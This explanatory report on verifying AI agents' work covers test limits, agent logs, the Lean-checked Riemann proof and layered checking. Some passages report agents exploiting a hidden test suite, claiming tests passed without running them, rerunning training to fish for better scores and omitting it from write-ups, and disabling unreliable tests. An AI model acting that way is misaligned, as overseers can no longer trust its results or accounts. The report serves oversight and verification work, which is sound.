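### Recalculating results and running code

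Recalculating a result can expose a mistake in the working, but using the same data and method will repeat any error in them. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined 579 scientific findings that had fully reproduced. The researchers still linked 55 of them (9.5%) to an alternative analysis by at least one AI analyst, and 14 to alternatives by at least two. An alternative doesn't prove the original analysis wrong, and a reviewer judged that one alternative only clarified the interpretation.

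Tests of code have a similar limit. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied 893 runs in which the model Qwen3.6-27B tried to repair software and passed a test it had chosen to run. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the patches. In about half the runs, the model had run tests from the same file or module as the hidden tests, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

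A test can be sound and still cover too little. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a generated test that failed on the original code of Django, a web framework, and passed on the agent's patch, as a good test should. The patch still failed the official tests because it lacked other required behavior. Failing a correct test proves that something is wrong, but passing one doesn't show that the code works in untested cases.

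Missing tests can also hide improvements. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes 129 reruns in which an agent fixed a real defect without changing the test results. One of the defects let users bypass permissions in the forum software NodeBB, and no test exercised that behavior. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) states that a patch can pass every test and still break an unwritten business rule.

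An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it instead of solving the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite (METR, 2026).

### Comparing an agent's account with its log

Software records an agent's tool calls as they happen, so the log doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their logs across 5,851 coding sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating proposed code change number 117, although its log contained no command to create one.

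The researchers used software to match claims that named a file or command, and a model to judge most of the others. The model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, compared with 36% in hand coding of the same claims. The sample wasn't representative of all claims, but the gap is large enough to show that giving a verifier the log doesn't guarantee a careful reading. For a claim such as "All tests pass", a developer can instead use software to look for the test command and its result.

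Logs are also useful when every sentence in an account is true. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Fable's transcript describes its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted its own.

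If a method has no effect and each run beats the baseline half the time by chance, the best of five runs will beat it 97% of the time. A verifier that compared the best run's reported score with the saved result would find a match, because the run did achieve that score. It would need the record of the other four runs to detect that the score is weak evidence that the method works. Owen and Bye found that Fable's method didn't improve performance, and that Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method.

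Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of flaw in research by AI agents, including test data leaking into training and selective reporting of the best results. Half the projects had the flaw in question.

| Evidence given to the verifier | Accuracy | Flaws caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
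|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the verifier did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped a lot, but the verifier still raised many false alarms for a person to deal with. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and altered the logs to match, so results may differ for flaws that occur naturally.

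A developer can also build the account directly from the log. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), structured reports made this way were more faithful and complete than those a model wrote freely. Neither kind of report can include an experiment the agent ran outside the logged environment.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof checker leaves the least room for doubt. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

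The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions separately.

| Question | How they checked it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
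| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several proof checkers accepted it |

Software can settle the last three questions. The first needs people, because a proof checker has no access to what a mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

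for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because an agent could prove it and appear to have solved the original problem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", whatever its content.

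Such mismatches are common enough to check for. According to Xena, about 38 of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed so.

This risk is very low for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof. Longer statements are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math formalized in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

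Relying on a pass also means assuming that the checker works. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs in its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which included adding four other checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a bug in one checker would hopefully be absent from the others.

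Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, and an independent checker found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations the proof depends on. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof is therefore correct, but passing the check doesn't show why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's readable guide ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. Very few claims in research reports can be checked this way, since most have no precise formal statement.

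### New measurements and claims without a test

A new measurement can test a claim that no existing document settles. Luo and colleagues describe Robin, an AI system that proposes possible drugs and refines its proposals using the results of laboratory tests run by human researchers. If the instruments and controls were sound, a positive result shows that a compound had an effect in that experiment. Whether it would help patients has to be tested separately.

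Engineers could likewise load the footbridge to find out whether it can carry an ambulance. They couldn't measure the year it opened, so a verifier would still have to search for records of the opening. A forecast can't be tested until its date arrives, and a judgment such as "The repair was worth the money" depends partly on what the council values.

### Dividing the work among software, models and people

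A research report usually mixes all these kinds of claims, so developers combine several checks. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes an agent that wrote more than 2,500 words about an old COBOL program in five minutes. The customer's experts read the first lines and said, "Looks good to me on first glance". The article recommends writing down who performs each check, what it costs, what it proves and what result it produces. These are four of its checks for documentation and new code.

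| Check | Performed by | What a pass proves, according to Microsoft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the text mentions exists in the code, and the text covers all the code | Software | No hallucinations, and nothing missing | A list of everything in the code |
| An expert reviews the business rules in one module | Person | The rules in that module are accurate | Each rule confirmed or corrected |
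| Tests based on the described uses run on the old system | Software and a model | The description matches the system in those cases | Pass or fail for each case |
| New code gives the same results on a realistic sample of data | Software and a person | The code is correct for that kind of data | A list of records that differ |

The claim in the first row is too strong, because a description can name a real part of the program and be wrong about what it does. This check rules out invented names but not false statements. Microsoft gives no error rates for any of the checks. Its advice about results is still useful, because an expert who has to confirm or correct each rule produces a record that others can act on, whereas they can't tell from "looks good" which rules the expert read.

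Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes a layered design in daily use. Software first formats, builds and tests the agent's code. Then a model compares the change with the original instructions, mainly to catch agents that do more than they were asked, such as disabling an unreliable test. Over thousands of sessions, the model rejected about a quarter of the changes, and the agent corrected course in half of those cases. Spotify hadn't yet tested the model's accuracy against human labels, so these figures don't show how many rejections were right or how many bad changes passed.

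For research reports, software can verify identifiers, dates, exact quotations and arithmetic. A model can judge matters of interpretation, such as whether a passage supports a paraphrase, and people can judge claims that are disputed or have serious consequences. Software can also take over some checks that people keep repeating, once someone writes them down. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) gives the example of a rule that rejects any database change that drops a column without a step to fill in the data elsewhere.

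Some claims can be only partly tested against something other than text. In *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, a model writes the formula for a calculation, ordinary software computes it, and a second model checks that the formula fits the rule. The computation is reliable, but a wrong formula can still get through if both models misread the rule.

### Checking one revenue figure

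Suppose an agent writes, "In 2025, revenue rose 12% to $56 million", and cites a news article. The company and all its figures are invented. A layered check might produce these verdicts.

| Question | Checked by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the article contain "revenue rose 12% to $56 million"? | Software | Yes |
| Does 12% follow from the article's figures? | Software | Yes, $56 million ÷ $50 million = 1.12 |
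| Is the accounting period right? | Model | No, the figure is for the year to 31 March 2026 |
| Does the company's filing confirm the figures? | Software | Yes, for the year to March 2026 |
| Does the reader need more context? | Person | Yes, an acquisition added $4 million |
| Did the company record its revenue correctly? | Nobody | Not checked |

The article's two figures can only roughly confirm its 12% growth claim if both are rounded to the nearest million, because growth could then be anywhere from 9.9% to 14.1%. The filing gives $55.96 million and $50.01 million, which is growth of 11.9%, so 12% is a fair rounding.

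Two research systems automate this part of the work. *VeriFin* (2026) takes values from the machine-readable data in company filings, does the calculation independently of the claim, and abstains when it lacks evidence. *FinGround* (2026) matches each figure's value, unit, period and company, and recomputes derived figures with a tolerance of 0.5%. In a pilot with analysts, FinGround missed 27 hallucinations over 1,847 queries, a miss rate of 3.8%. About 15 of these were calculated figures whose inputs it hadn't retrieved. A verifier that can't find the inputs should report that it didn't check the calculation.

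The period is wrong, because three months of the company's accounting year fall in 2026. The acquisition doesn't make the claim false, but revenue would have grown by only 3.9% without it. A potential investor would probably want to know that, so a person should review the claim.

Even the filing is a text written by the company. A match with the filing proves that the company reported $55.96 million, and an auditor's opinion makes serious errors less likely. Testing whether the sales took place would require the contracts and bank records, and the company might still restate its revenue later.

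### Reporting each verdict separately

The revenue claim passed three of the four checks by software and the model, so its combined score would be 75%. A reader couldn't tell from that number that the growth rate is right and the period is wrong. With separate verdicts, an editor can fix the sentence by changing a few words. Rubinstein likewise lists the status of each check on the Riemann proof, so anyone who distrusts one checker can see what the others found.

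Separate figures also help in judging the checks themselves. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording how many wrong patches a method catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases remain unresolved, and what resources the validation requires. A method that looks accurate may have left the hard cases unresolved.

A verifier must be allowed to answer "not checked." Suppose that 60 of a report's 100 claims pass, 5 fail, and the verifier can't test the other 35. The pass rate is 92% if the developer leaves out the untested claims, 95% if they count as passes, and 60% if they count as failures. A developer who publishes all three counts doesn't have to choose how to score the untested claims.

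The verifier should also record why it didn't check a claim. *Kosmos* (2025), which describes an AI system for scientific research, had experts mark the system's statements as supported, refuted or unsure. It then reviewed every "unsure" to find out whether the expert couldn't do the analysis or the statement was unclear, and clarified the unclear statements before asking again. Readers of a research report who see a reason such as "No records from that year survive" will know that further searching probably won't help.
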